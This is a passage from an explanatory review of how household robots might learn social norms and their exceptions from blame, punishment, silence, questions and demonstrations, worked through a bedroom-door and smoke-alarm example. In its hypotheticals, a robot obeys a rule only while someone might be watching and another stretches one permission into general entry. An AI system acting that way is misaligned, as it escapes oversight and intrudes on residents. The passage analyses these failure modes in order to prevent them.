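The preferred model ranked first for litter but last of the three full models for trays, where a model without norms did just as well. On average, there was little difference between it and the closest alternative. Answers to a different set of questions support it better. Participants said that a norm would make people more likely to want to return a tray, and also more likely to return it regardless of what they wanted. Tan and Ong suspect that participants differed in their theories. Many participants were also sure that the norm existed before they saw anything,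 so their belief had little room to rise.

All the full models account for the bystander's own wants. Someone who asks for the tray to be returned may simply need the table. Similarly, Mara may object to Tom's visit because her room is a mess that day, and a robot that ignores this possibility will treat her objection as stronger evidence of a rule than it is.

### "The alarm was going off" and "I thought it was the cupboard"

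*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) cites research in which people contested about 95% of complaints made to their face. Such replies can teach the robot more than the complaint does, because they often include a condition that overrides the norm and that nobody had stated before.

*A Theory of Blame* explains which replies work. Its "path model" describes the questions people go through before they blame someone:

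1. Did something happen that violated a norm?
2. Did a person cause it?
3. Did that person do it intentionally?
4. If so, what were their reasons, and do those reasons justify the act?
5. If not, should they have prevented it, and could they have?

In a justification, the person answers the fourth question with a reason the community accepts. In an excuse, they answer the fifth by showing that they had no duty or no ability to prevent what happened. They can also dispute an earlier step by denying that there was a norm or that they were involved in what happened. If Mara tells Tom off and then accepts his reply, the robot should draw a different lesson depending on which kind of reply he gave.

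| Tom's reply, which Mara accepts | Kind of reply | Lesson for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| "We dropped that rule last week." | Denies the norm | The rule is no longer in force |
| "That was the wind." | Denies causing it | Nothing about exceptions |
| "The alarm was going off." | Justification | The alarm is probably an override condition |
| "It was dark, and I thought it was the linen cupboard." | Excuse | The rule holds, and darkness is not an override condition |

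The last two are easy to confuse if the robot records only whether Mara stayed angry. In both cases she calms down and Tom has mentioned a feature of the situation. A robot that looks for what distinguishes forgiven entries from blamed ones will pick out "dark" as readily as "alarm", and may start opening bedroom doors at night. It needs to determine whether Tom meant to enter that room, because the feature he mentions is a reason for entering if he did and an explanation of his mistake if he didn't.

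A rejected reply is useful too. If Tom says he wanted his charger and Mara is still angry, the rule holds and fetching a charger doesn't override it.

An accepted justification doesn't fully settle the scope of the exception. Malle and colleagues point out that a mistaken belief can justify an act, as long as the belief is sensible. If Tom rushed in because he smelled burning, and it turned out to be toast, Mara may well accept his reason. The override condition is then something like "you have good reason to think there is a fire", and the robot would be wrong to learn an exception for toast. Worse acts also need stronger justifications, so a reason that is good enough for opening a door may not be good enough for breaking it down.

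Blame can also be absent because of the second step, since people don't blame an actor who can't understand the norm or control their behaviour to follow it. If a visiting toddler wanders into Mara's room and nobody minds, the robot shouldn't conclude that the rule has an exception for that afternoon.

When Malle and colleagues published the model, researchers had tested its parts but not the whole. They had a lot of evidence that intentions and foresight affect blame, but much less about the duty to prevent harm, because most experiments had used stories in which that duty was obvious.

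A robot that missed an incident can infer what happened from who gets blamed. In *Inference from social evaluation*, Davis, Allen and colleagues gave people short stories. In one, a group project fails and Andrew blames George more than Amanda, and readers infer that George made less effort. Across three experiments, participants drew similarly systematic conclusions about people's actions, abilities and social roles. Bayesian models that worked backwards from blame or praise predicted their answers well. If Tom and a guest both went into Mara's room and she blamed only Tom, a robot could infer either that only Tom knew the rule or that the rule applies only to residents. To decide between these, it would need to see how Mara reacts when a guest who knows the rule goes in.

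### Whose rebuke it is

So far p_pun has been the same for everyone, although a rebuke from a fair-minded person ought to count for more than one from somebody with a grudge. Radkani and Saxe (2023), in *What people learn from punishment*, propose that observers judge the act and the punisher at the same time. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in a later paper also called *What people learn from punishment*, extend the model to punishers who gain or lose by punishing. Leaving out the constants, it is

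value of a response = goodwill × effect on the person punished + concern for justice × how well the response fits the offence + selfishness × effect on the punisher

Effects are negative when harmful, and goodwill is negative when the punisher is hostile. The noisy-rational formula turns these values into probabilities for punishing harshly, mildly or not at all. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to update beliefs about how wrong the act was together with beliefs about the punisher's goodwill, concern for justice and selfishness.

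The experiments used invented societies so that participants would have no prior opinions about the acts. In one story, an authority catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". In Radkani and Saxe's study of 100 people, when participants had read that the authority cared about justice, they rated a punished act about 1.7 points more wrong on a seven-point scale than an unpunished one. When they had read that the authority didn't particularly care about justice, the difference was about 0.8. Radkani and colleagues repeated this with 358 people and found differences of about 1.3 and 0.7.

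Participants who were already sure that the act was harmless hardly changed their minds about it, but they came to think the authority was less just. Similarly, a robot that is too sure of its alarm exception could see Mara rebuke Tom for going in during an alarm, conclude that she is being unfair, and keep the exception.

Repeated punishment doesn't necessarily bring people to agree that an act is wrong. In another experiment, Radkani and colleagues showed participants four harsh punishments in a row for the same act. People who were initially unsure about the act but trusted the authority came to agree with those who had thought it wrong from the start. People who initially thought it harmless remained 2 points away from those who had always thought it wrong, and these two groups now also differed by 1.7 points on whether the authority was just. All of them could have reasoned correctly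 from their initial beliefs.

The relationship between the two people also matters. Participants learned somewhat more about an act when an ally punished it or a competitor let it pass, because they didn't expect either response. By the same logic, the robot can learn more from Mara's silence if she and Tom have been quarrelling all week, since she would have welcomed a reason to complain.

The earlier illustration can include this by giving each pair of people their own probabilities. Suppose Mara is so annoyed with Tom that she snaps at him 20% of the time when he has done nothing wrong. The probability that she rebukes him is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44 if the rule binds and 0.2 if it doesn't, so her rebuke is only 2.2 times as likely if the rule binds. A robot that still assumed a rate of 1% instead of 20% would calculate that it was 31 times as likely.

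On new stories that varied the authority's bias and self-interest, the model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.87 with changes in people's judgments of wrongness, compared with about 0.70 for simpler models based on the punishment's severity and its effect on the punisher. The results show how American adults interpreted punishment in short stories, and a robot using the model might not learn the rules of a real household.

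### When nobody objects

People have reasons to keep quiet that have nothing to do with exceptions. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* explains that blame can harm the critic, the person criticised and the community, so communities expect critics to have evidence. Witnesses therefore probably hold back most when they aren't sure that the act was wrong. If Tom opens the door after a single chirp from the alarm, Mara may not know whether the chirp justified it. Her silence is then weak evidence in a borderline case, where the robot most needs to know what she thinks.

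A robot that overestimates how often people object will be too quick to infer exceptions from silence. Suppose it assumes that witnesses object to 60% of forbidden entries, but in this household they object to only 10%. After witnesses stay silent nine times, the robot calculates odds of 25 to 1 in favor of an exception. With the correct rate, the odds would be 1.6 to 1.

Favouritism is harder to correct for, because it means the silences aren't independent evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody in the family ever tells Tom off. Then even if the rule binds him, there is at least a 50% chance that every entry of his meets with silence, so no number of silences can favour the exception by more than 2 to 1. Even with a 10% chance of favouritism the limit is 10 to 1. To reach 20 to 1, the robot has to watch somebody else go in, or see the family rebuke Tom for something.

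Closeness can look like an exception too. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, model the discomfort of an act between two people as

discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

where risk is how much the act exposes one person to the other, intimacy runs from 0 to 1, and γ sets how quickly intimacy reduces the discomfort. Sharing a burrito is awkward for colleagues and ordinary for a couple. Across six experiments with 1,554 participants, the model captured what people inferred about others' desires, surroundings and relationships from acts like these. If Mara's partner goes into her room during an alarm and she doesn't object, the likeliest explanation may be that the partner is always welcome. The robot can check this on a quiet evening. If the partner walks in then as well, the alarm had nothing to do with it.

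Observers can also misread leniency. Radkani and Saxe suggest that when an authority is lenient because of special circumstances, observers may conclude that it doesn't care enough about justice. If Mara let Tom off because of the alarm, a robot without an alarm sensor would infer that she didn't care much about the door.

### Avoiding the rebuke without learning the rule

People treat punishment as a message as well as a penalty, so a robot that skips this inference and learns to avoid rebukes by trial and error could miss what the rebukes mean. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates disapproval to work as well as a harmful one. Mara's raised eyebrow is meant to work this way, by communicating disapproval without causing harm.

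A robot that weighs a rebuke only as a penalty will often enter a forbidden room anyway. Suppose a look into the room is worth 2.2 points to the robot, as it was to the residents earlier, and a rebuke takes away 5. If residents see and object to 30% of forbidden entries, the average penalty for going in is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points, so the robot goes in. Raising the penalty for a rebuke to 10 points would keep it out, but only while somebody might be watching. When the house is empty, the expected penalty is zero, so the robot has in effect learned the exception "unless nobody is home".

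The simulated agents in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) show disapproval by zapping each other with a beam. Each agent receives a record of every occasion when one agent could have zapped another, and trains a classifier on it to predict whether the group would approve of a given behaviour. The agents also have a built-in motivation to disapprove of whatever the group disapproves of. In two tasks that reward cooperation, groups of these agents developed norms that reduced free-riding and increased everyone's rewards.

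The record counts every unused opportunity to zap as approval. That would be a poor assumption in a household where people are reluctant to criticize. If witnesses object to three in ten forbidden bedroom entries, the other seven are recorded as approved, and a classifier that chose the more common label would label entry as permitted. A Bayesian learner would compare that objection rate with the one in a hundred it expects for harmless acts, and infer that there is a rule.

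Vinitsky and colleagues studied how groups form norms, which is a different problem from learning a household's existing norms. Their agents amplify patterns that arise by chance early in training, because each agent joins in the disapproval it observes. This helps a group settle on one way of cooperating, but the resulting norm can be arbitrary. In a house with several such robots, a few unnoticed entries could lead the robots to learn an exception that no resident granted.

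## How many examples does it take to learn an exception?

Whether a robot learns from blame, corrections or demonstrations, it can learn about an exception only from occasions when the override condition holds, or from someone's answer about such an occasion. Smoke alarms rarely sound, and when one does, many other things are also true, so a single example may not show which feature of the situation justified the exception. The number of examples a robot needs depends on how rare the exception is, how many features of the context could matter, and who chooses the examples.

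### Waiting for an alarm

Suppose the alarm is sounding on 2% of the occasions when the robot watches a closed bedroom door, and each occasion is independent. The chance that n occasions include no alarm is 0.98ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 149. The robot therefore needs 149 random occasions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one alarm. When a condition is rare, dividing 3 by its frequency gives nearly the same number.

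| How often the alarm is sounding | Occasions for a 95% chance of one alarm | Of two alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 50 | 149 | 236 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

One alarm is often not enough to learn the exception. In the earlier Bayesian example, the exception reached a probability of 0.95 only after a second alarm during which residents went in, and they went in during only half of the alarms.

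If the robot passes the door 20 times a day and one pass in 1,000 coincides with an alarm, 2,995 passes take about five months. This estimate is optimistic because real occasions come in clusters. A robot that passes the door six times during one long alarm has still seen only one alarm.

### Which of ten features matters

After seeing an alarm, the robot still has to work out that the alarm was what mattered. Suppose it records ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the alarm is sounding, whether it is a test, whether it is evening and whether Mara is home. The exception is some combination of these, perhaps "the alarm is sounding and it is not a test". The combination can require each feature to be present or absent, or ignore it, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible exceptions.

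Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, gives a short proof of how many random examples are enough for any finite list of hypotheses. For 5% error with 95% confidence, it goes like this:

1. Call a combination bad if it gives the wrong answer on more than 5% of occasions.
2. A bad combination has less than a 0.95 chance of being right on a random occasion, so it fits m of them in a row with probability below 0.95ᵐ.
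3. At most 59,049 combinations are bad, so the chance that any bad one fits all m occasions is below 59,049 × 0.95ᵐ.
4. Choose m large enough to bring this figure down to 0.05.

The usual formula, which rounds up slightly, is

m ≥ (1 ÷ error) × (ln(number of hypotheses) + ln(1 ÷ chance of failure))

Here that is 20 × (10.99 + 3.00), or about 280 examples. Each additional feature adds only 22 more.

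This guarantee doesn't ensure that the robot learns a rare exception. If the alarm sounds on 2% of occasions, a robot that never enters is wrong only 2% of the time, so it already meets the 5% target. In practice, 280 occasions would include about five or six alarms, and a learner that has to fit them all can't ignore the exception. It could still learn something too narrow, such as "the alarm is sounding and it is evening". Guaranteeing that the robot gets at least half of the alarms right requires an error target of 1%, which takes 1,399 examples. Guaranteeing nine in ten would take 6,991.

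### Ten questions

A robot that can ask questions needs far fewer examples. Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, point out that a learner with one positive example can identify such a combination by changing one feature at a time and asking about each change. After Mara sends the robot in, it could ask whether it may also go in when the alarm is silent, in the morning, when she is out, and so on. If she says no to the silent alarm but yes to the morning, the robot learns that the alarm matters and the time of day doesn't. The silent-alarm case is a near miss, a forbidden case that differs from a permitted one in a single relevant feature.

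With ten features, one permitted case and ten reliable answers identify the combination exactly. The permitted case rules out every combination that contradicts it. For example, the alarm was sounding in that case, so the exception can't require silence. That leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and each answer halves that number.

Without a permitted case to start from, the robot would need at least 16 questions and possibly as many as 1,024. It would ask about combinations at random, and it couldn't tell from a "no" which feature was wrong. Mara's single "go in" can save the robot about a thousand questions.

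The answers do have to be reliable. If Mara answers each question correctly with probability 0.95, the chance that she gets all ten right is only 0.60. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises that chance to 0.93 if her mistakes are independent, but few residents would be willing to answer 30 questions about one door.

### What a helpful teacher can save

Mara already knows which features matter, so she can do better than the robot's questions. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, define the teaching dimension of a set of rules as the number of well-chosen examples that is enough to single out any rule in the set. For a combination with r relevant features out of n, a teacher needs r + 2 examples, or n + 1 if that is smaller. The exception for real alarms has two relevant features, so four cases are enough:

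| Case | May the robot go in? |
|---|---|
| Real alarm, on the evening when Mara sent the robot in | Yes |
| Real alarm, with the other eight features all reversed | Yes |
| That same evening, but with the alarm silent | No |
| That same evening, but the alarm is only a test | No |

Most of the saving in examples comes from reversing eight features at once, which shows that none of them matters. The robot couldn't rely on this shortcut in its own questions, because after a "no" it couldn't tell which of the eight had made the difference.

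Real teachers are less efficient. Cakmak and Thomaz asked people to teach a virtual agent the concept "house", defined as a pink triangle on top of a square. The objects had six features, three of them relevant, so five examples would have been enough. People taught much better than random selection, but not optimally. Instructions helped them change all the irrelevant features at once, but most lost track of which features they had already varied when they had to produce the near misses.

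Cakmak and Thomaz therefore had the teacher give two positive examples that differed in every irrelevant feature, then let the agent ask questions. All ten participants in this group taught the complete concept with an optimal or nearly optimal number of examples. The teachers decided when the agent could ask. In another of Cakmak and Thomaz's experiments, people had preferred this control to a constant stream of questions. The same approach would suit Mara, who could describe two very different fires and let the robot ask about the near misses.

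Some override conditions are a matter of degree, such as how much smoke the robot's sensor has to detect. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways to learn a threshold on a scale from 0 to 1 to within 0.001. A learner would need on the order of 1,000 random examples, but only about 10 well-chosen questions, because each answer halves the remaining range. A teacher can convey the threshold with two examples, one just below it and one just above.

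These savings require the teacher to know how the learner learns. Zhu and colleagues show this with a learner that fits a straight line but shrinks its slope towards zero. An accurate example leaves the slope too shallow, so the teacher has to give an exaggerated one. A robot with a strong prior against exceptions would similarly underreact to one accurate example from Mara. Zhu and colleagues suggest a learner could help by describing the examples it needs. The robot could ask Mara for "the least smoke that would justify going in, and the most that wouldn't".

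*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies the idea to demonstrations. It looks for the smallest set from which a learner can find a reward function whose best policy performs nearly as well as the teacher's. This target has the same weakness as the 5% error target, because a robot that ignores alarms would perform almost as well on average unless the reward function heavily penalized mistakes during alarms.

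### Several exceptions to one rule

The door rule could have more than one exception, and a single combination can't express "a smoke alarm or a call for help". Rivest's decision lists can. A decision list is a series of conditions, each with an answer, and the learner uses the answer of whichever condition applies first. Rivest describes it as a general pattern with exceptions, which come early in the list. For the bedroom door, a list might be:

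1. If the alarm is only a test, do not open the door.
2. Otherwise, if the alarm is sounding, you may open it.
3. Otherwise, if somebody inside calls for help, you may open it.
4. Otherwise, do not open it.

The order of the list matters. If somebody calls for help during an alarm test, the robot stays outside under this list, but the call for help should come first. In ripple-down rules, by contrast, each exception belongs to a particular parent rule.

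Rivest's algorithm for learning a list looks for a condition where all the examples that meet it have the same answer. It makes that condition the next item, removes the examples it covers, and repeats until none remain. If some list fits the examples, the algorithm will find one. But it assumes that nobody breaks the rules. If Tom goes in for his charger, it will either add an item that permits his visit or report that no list fits. Rivest left open the problem of learning from such noisy examples.

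Lists also take more examples to learn than single combinations, because there are many more possible lists. With ten features and one feature per condition, Rivest's formula gives 1,360 random examples for 5% error with 95% confidence. If each condition can combine two features, it gives about 21,700. These figures are too high, since many lists that look different give the same answers, but they show that a more expressive language can need many more examples.

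A better algorithm can reduce the number of extra examples that irrelevant features require. According to *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms*, the number of examples that Rivest's algorithm needs grows in proportion to the length of the list times the number of features. A learner that keeps every list that fits the examples so far and takes a majority vote needs a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. But its computing time rises so steeply with the length of the list that it is practical only for short lists.

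Goldman and Kearns calculate that a helpful teacher needs at most 2n − 1 examples to teach a list over n features when each condition requires one feature to be present. For ten features, the maximum is 19. Ten examples show what each feature does alone, and the other nine show which feature takes priority when several conflict, as when someone calls for help during an alarm test.

Not every rule is this easy to teach. Lee, Servedio and Wan note that for many kinds of rules, the number of examples needed to teach the hardest rule grows exponentially, although the average rule can be much easier. Goldman and Kearns give a simple case of a hard rule. Suppose the robot knows that the door rule has either no exception or an exception in exactly one of the 1,024 situations that ten features can describe. Mara can teach an exception with one example, but to teach that there is none, she has to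 go through all 1,024 situations, because any one she leaves out could be the exception. Saying "there are no other exceptions" would be much quicker.

### Conflicting answers and missing answers

To ask good questions, a robot must track where its evidence is weak, and a single probability doesn't show this. A robot that assigns a probability of 0.5 to being allowed to enter during an alarm test might have received five yes answers and five no answers, or no answers at all.

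Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, separate these cases with Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence. It replaces the probability with an interval. The lower end, called belief, is the support for a claim. The upper end, called plausibility, is 1 minus the support for the opposite. With no evidence, the interval is [0, 1]. Each new answer moves both ends:

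new end = p₁ × old end + p₂ × answer

where the answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. With p₂ = 0.2, the intervals for entering a bedroom might look like this:

| What the robot has heard | Interval |
|---|---|
| Nothing | [0, 1] |
| One yes | [0.20, 1] |
| Ten answers, alternating between yes and no | [0.40, 0.50] |
| Ten answers, all no | [0, 0.11] |

The interval's width depends only on how many answers the robot has heard, and its position depends on what they were. If the interval is wide, the robot should ask whether it may go in. If it is narrow and near the middle, asking again won't help much. The robot should instead ask what differed between the times the answer was yes and the times it was no, because its description of the context probably lacks a feature that matters. A Bayesian learner could also tell these two cases apart by tracking a range of possible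 probabilities, but it would need a prior.

Sarathy and colleagues tested the method on people's judgments of what is allowed in pictures of a library and a boardroom. Everyone thought reading was allowed in the library, and 42% thought talking was. The learner's intervals were [0.63, 1] for reading and [0.27, 0.64] for talking, equally wide because it had received the same number of answers about each. It had no data on drinking in the library, so that interval remained [0, 1].

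A second simulated learner was unsure which room it was in while crossing from the library to the boardroom, and counted what it saw during the crossing towards both rooms. Its interval for talking in the library was narrower, at [0.57, 0.78], but no longer included the true value of 0.42. Its interval for drinking in the library also narrowed, to [0.29, 0.89], although it had no data about drinking there. A household robot that sometimes mistakes the oven timer for the smoke alarm would become overconfident in the same way.

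### Three questions in each room

Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, tried such intervals on Pepper, a humanoid robot. They drove it through ten places on a university campus: two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens. In each place, Pepper asked at most three yes-or-no questions about whether it was allowed to do an action, such as walk or talk quietly, chosen at random from a set of six. An experimenter typed the answers. Ayub and Wagner set the limit at three questions, which took about ten seconds, to avoid annoying people.

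Pepper got answers for 24 of the 30 pairs of an action and a kind of room. For six of those 24 pairs, it got both a yes and a no. These 30 answers cover every question it could have asked, so whenever Pepper repeated a question in a second room of the same kind, it got the opposite answer. For example, talking quietly was forbidden in one library and allowed in the other.

This casts doubt on the other 18 answers, which Pepper had heard only once. It still recorded them with complete certainty, as [0, 0] or [1, 1], because Ayub and Wagner started each interval from the first answer instead of from [0, 1]. A wide interval in Pepper's records therefore indicated conflicting answers rather than missing ones.

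With six questions for each kind of room and six actions, Pepper could have filled the gaps by asking about every pair of room and action exactly once. But then it would have found none of the six conflicts, and a conflict may be the first sign of an exception. A household robot should therefore use some of its questions on cases it already has an answer for. How many depends on how serious a mistake would be.

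### Choosing what to watch

A robot can also choose which demonstrations to request. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, describe a method that does this in four steps:

1. Fit a model of the forbidden region that gives both an estimate and a level of uncertainty at every point.
2. Find the point on the estimated boundary where the model is most uncertain.
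3. Choose a start and a goal so that the shortest permitted path will probably pass close to that point.
4. Ask for a demonstration from that start to that goal, add it to the data and repeat.

They compared this with choosing the starts and goals at random. On the hardest of three obstacles for a simulated wheeled vehicle, the method correctly classified 99.56% of test points as forbidden or permitted, compared with 94.92% for random choice. For a simulated quadcopter, the figures were 99.19% and 94.23%. Random choice therefore led to about 11 times as many errors for the vehicle and 7 times as many for the quadcopter.

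The forbidden regions in these tests were physical obstacles, and in the simulations a computer produced the demonstrations. In Tom's house, the robot could ask him to carry laundry between two places on either side of a bedroom, which would reveal more than most of his trips. The alarm case is harder because the robot can't ask for a demonstration during a fire, so it would have to stage or describe the situation.

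The robot could learn the exception by describing two situations and asking which is better. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot shows a person two possible behaviours and asks which one they prefer. It chooses pairs that differ in the features it is still unsure about, and assumes that the person ignores the other features. For the door, the robot could show itself entering in both versions, with the alarm sounding in only one. If it also moved faster in one of them, Mara might choose based on speed, and the robot would draw the wrong conclusion about the alarm.

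### Comparing the experiments

The number of examples in norm-learning experiments ranges from two or three to several hundred.

| Study | What the learner received | Result | Did the norms have exceptions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richards | Two or three corrected cases per rule | Rules precise enough for pathologists | Yes |
| Tan and colleagues | Half of the permissions for 20 blocks | Predicted 94.5% of permissions when it knew the owners | No |
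| Cranefield and colleagues | 20 journeys | 65% precision and 96% recall, with 1% violations | No |
| Ayub and Wagner | 30 answers | Answers for 24 of 30 pairs | No |
| Scobee and Sastry | 100 demonstrations | Found all three types of constraint but missed one ban | No |
| Oldenburg and Tan | 300 steps of watching three agents | 32% precision and 83% recall | No |
| Guo and colleagues | 500 demonstrations per task | Waiter behaved like the demonstrator | Yes |

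The example counts in these studies aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that ripple-down rules learn 200 times faster than Guo and colleagues' method. A demonstration contains many decisions, while an answer settles one. The pathologists also told the system which feature mattered, and Richards's figure leaves out the reports that needed no correction. Cranefield and colleagues' learner started with a list of norms that included the true ones, while Guo and colleagues' had to learn its reward functions from scratch. The studies also measure success differently, and a learner can predict most permissions correctly but still miss a rare one.

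The comparison is even harder when exceptions are rare. If only one in 1,000 of Guo and colleagues' demonstrations had included a hungry guest, a learner shown 500 demonstrations would have had a 39% chance of seeing at least one. Reporting how often the override condition arose and how many near misses the learner saw would be more informative.

Counting the examples a learner saw can greatly overstate how many it used. In Li and colleagues' simulated community, language-model agents formed most of their beliefs about the norm early on and then made little progress, although they kept breaking norms and being sanctioned. One agent kept a belief while others made 173 compliant moves that contradicted it, and revised it only after breaking the norm itself.

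## How does a robot keep one permitted exception from becoming a general permission?

With a rare exception, the robot often has a single example and must act before it gets another. Mara said "go in" once, while the smoke alarm was sounding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot can tell apart 100 situations in which it might stand at a closed bedroom door. Her permission could have any of these scopes:

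- this occasion only (1 situation)
- any alarm (4 situations)
- whenever Mara asks (20 situations)
- always (100 situations)

All of these interpretations fit what happened that evening. A robot will wait in the hallway at the next fire if it concludes that the exception applied only once, but it will walk in on Mara while she is asleep if it concludes that the exception always applies.

### Why small scopes gain

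Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, give a reason to lean towards the smaller scopes, known as the size principle. Suppose Mara picks her example at random from the situations she means to allow. If she means to allow all 100, the chance that she picks this particular one is 1/100. If she means only the four alarms, the chance is 1/4. A scope of n situations therefore gives one example a likelihood of 1/n, and two independent examples a likelihood of 1/n². With a prior of 0.25 for each scope, the posteriors are:

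| Scope | Situations | After one permission | After a second, at another alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| This occasion only | 1 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Any alarm | 4 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Whenever Mara asks | 20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Always | 100 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The second alarm rules out "this occasion only". The wider scopes still fit, but they make the two examples an unlikely coincidence. For example, if Mara meant "always", two random examples would both be alarms only once in 625 tries.

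*Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates the principle with dice. A friend picks one die from a set of dice with 6 to 10 sides, rolls it 12 times and never gets a number above 5. A six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to do this as a ten-sided one, but only about 32 times as likely as an eight-sided one. Scopes of similar size, such as "any alarm" and "any alarm except a test", are likewise harder to tell apart.

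The result also depends on how the robot counts situations. If it counts each combination of ten yes-or-no features as one situation, 512 of the 1,024 situations include an alarm, and two examples favour "any alarm" over "always" by 4 to 1 instead of 625 to 1. Since the principle assumes that examples are drawn at random, it makes more sense to weight each situation by how often it arises, which makes alarms rare again.

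### When nobody chose the example

Mara was reacting to the alarm, not choosing that evening as an example. She would have said "go in" under any scope that included that evening, so the likelihood is 1 for all four scopes, and the first permission leaves each at its prior of 0.25. A second alarm rules out "this occasion only" and leaves the other three at one third each. Twenty more alarms would still leave "always" at one third.

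Psychologists call it strong sampling when an example is drawn at random from the scope, and weak sampling when the occasion just came up. A robot that is unsure which applies can mix the two. If it assigns a 10% chance to Mara having picked the example, and all 100 situations are equally common, the likelihood of a scope with n situations is 0.1 × 1/n + 0.9 × 1/100. After one permission, the posteriors are 0.65, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.06, so even a small chance of deliberate choice restores most of the caution.

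During a fire, that chance is close to zero. It is much higher when Mara spends a quiet evening showing the robot when it may go in. The robot should therefore record how each permission came about and apply the size principle in full only to examples that somebody selected.

The robot should also avoid counting a repeated instruction as new evidence. If Mara shouts "go in" twice during the same alarm and the robot counts two independent examples, the probability of "this occasion only" rises to 0.94, although she has only repeated herself. Endress and Ahmed (2022) describe a parallel in language, where learners pick up a rule only if it occurs with many different words, however often they hear it with one. Similarly, ten entries to Mara's room are good evidence about her room but reveal less about bedrooms in general than entries to three different rooms would.

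### Enter, ask or stay out

Suppose a right entry is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs 9, and staying out is worth 0. If the robot believes with probability p that it may enter, going in is worth

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9

on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.9. Below that, the robot should ask or stay out. The table applies this to the next alarm, when Mara is out and can't tell it to go in, and to a quiet afternoon when she is home but has asked for nothing.

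| What the robot has to go on | Probability that it may enter at the next alarm | On the quiet afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| One permission, example chosen by Mara | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Two permissions, both examples chosen by Mara | 0.96 | 0.002 |
| One permission on a chance occasion | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Two permissions on chance occasions | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Only one of the eight figures is above 0.9, so this robot would almost never go in on its own.

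If somebody can answer at once, asking is often better than going in or staying out without asking. Suppose the robot loses 0.1 points for interrupting someone with a question, and the answer is always right. Asking is then worth p − 0.1, which beats staying out when p is above 0.1 and beats going in when p is below about 0.99. The robot should therefore still ask when p is 0.96, but not when p is 0.01, because interrupting Mara every afternoon would lose more points than the rare "yes" would gain.

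Fires change the calculation because a right entry could save a life. In general, the robot should enter when p is above

loss from a wrong entry ÷ (gain from a right entry + loss from a wrong entry)

If the gain rises from 1 point to 81 while the loss stays at 9, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.1. At the second alarm, even the most cautious robot in the table, with a probability of 0.20, should go in. A robot with a fixed threshold of 0.9 would stay outside while the person slept, because it had been given permission only once.

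False alarms raise the threshold again. If three alarms in four are burnt toast or tests, and a right entry is then worth only 1 point, the average gain is 21 and the threshold is 0.3. A probability of 0.20 no longer justifies going in, so if anyone is near, the robot should ask first. But in a real fire, waiting for an answer reduces the value of a right entry. If it halves that value, asking is worth about 8.0 points and going straight in about 8.9. The best time to ask is the morning after the first alarm, when a question is almost no trouble and Mara remembers what happened.

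With a variable threshold, the robot might enter when it shouldn't because it overestimates the gain. How far it would have to overestimate depends on what it believes about the exception's scope. On the quiet afternoon, a robot with a probability of 0.01 (0.0076 before rounding) would enter only if it expected a gain of about 1,170 points, while one with a probability of 0.25 would need to expect only 27. Lowering the threshold in emergencies is therefore much safer once the robot has good evidence against "always".

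### Refusals, expiry and limits

Near misses supply that evidence. Suppose the robot has been given permission twice, on chance occasions, and "any alarm", "whenever Mara asks" and "always" each have a probability of one third. On a quiet afternoon it asks whether it may go in, and Mara says no, which rules out "always". It then asks whether it may go in if the alarm sounds while she is out, and she says yes, which rules out "whenever Mara asks". Only "any alarm" remains, which twenty alarms on chance occasions could not have established. The two answers are informative under either sampling assumption, because a scope that predicts the wrong answer is ruled out however the case came up.

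Unreliable answers weaken the effect but don't eliminate it. If Mara gives the wrong answer one time in 20, her "no" divides the odds of "always" by 19, which lowers its probability from 0.33 to about 0.03.

A cruder safeguard is to let the permission expire when the alarm stops. The robot then doesn't have to infer the permission's scope, and a misunderstanding lasts minutes instead of months. The robot should still record the occasion, because the expired permission is evidence about what Mara may allow next time.

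If a permission never expires, a robot can reinforce its own mistake. Suppose it wrongly believes it may always enter, and residents object to 30% of its forbidden entries. It will make an average of 2.3 forbidden entries before one draws an objection. If it treats silence as approval, it will count each of those entries as further evidence of permission. Tan and colleagues' ownership robot could make this error because, in their later tests, it stored its own uncorrected decisions as data. A learner can avoid the error by treating only other people's statements and actions as evidence of permission, and by discounting silence after its own actions as it would after anyone else's.

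The robot can also limit a permission to the person who gave it, the door or the task. It might store "Mara's room, to look for someone asleep, while the alarm is sounding", which doesn't permit it to collect the laundry once inside. Limiting the permission to one door makes sense when Mara asks the robot to fetch her glasses, since she can't give it permission to enter Tom's room. In a fire, the same limit could stop the robot from reaching a guest asleep next door.

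All these limits make some extra work for the residents. Mara has to repeat a permission that has lapsed and answer questions about doors she doesn't care about. If the robot asks too often, she may tell it to go in at any time, and so give it the general permission that the limits were meant to prevent.

### How narrowly people read rules

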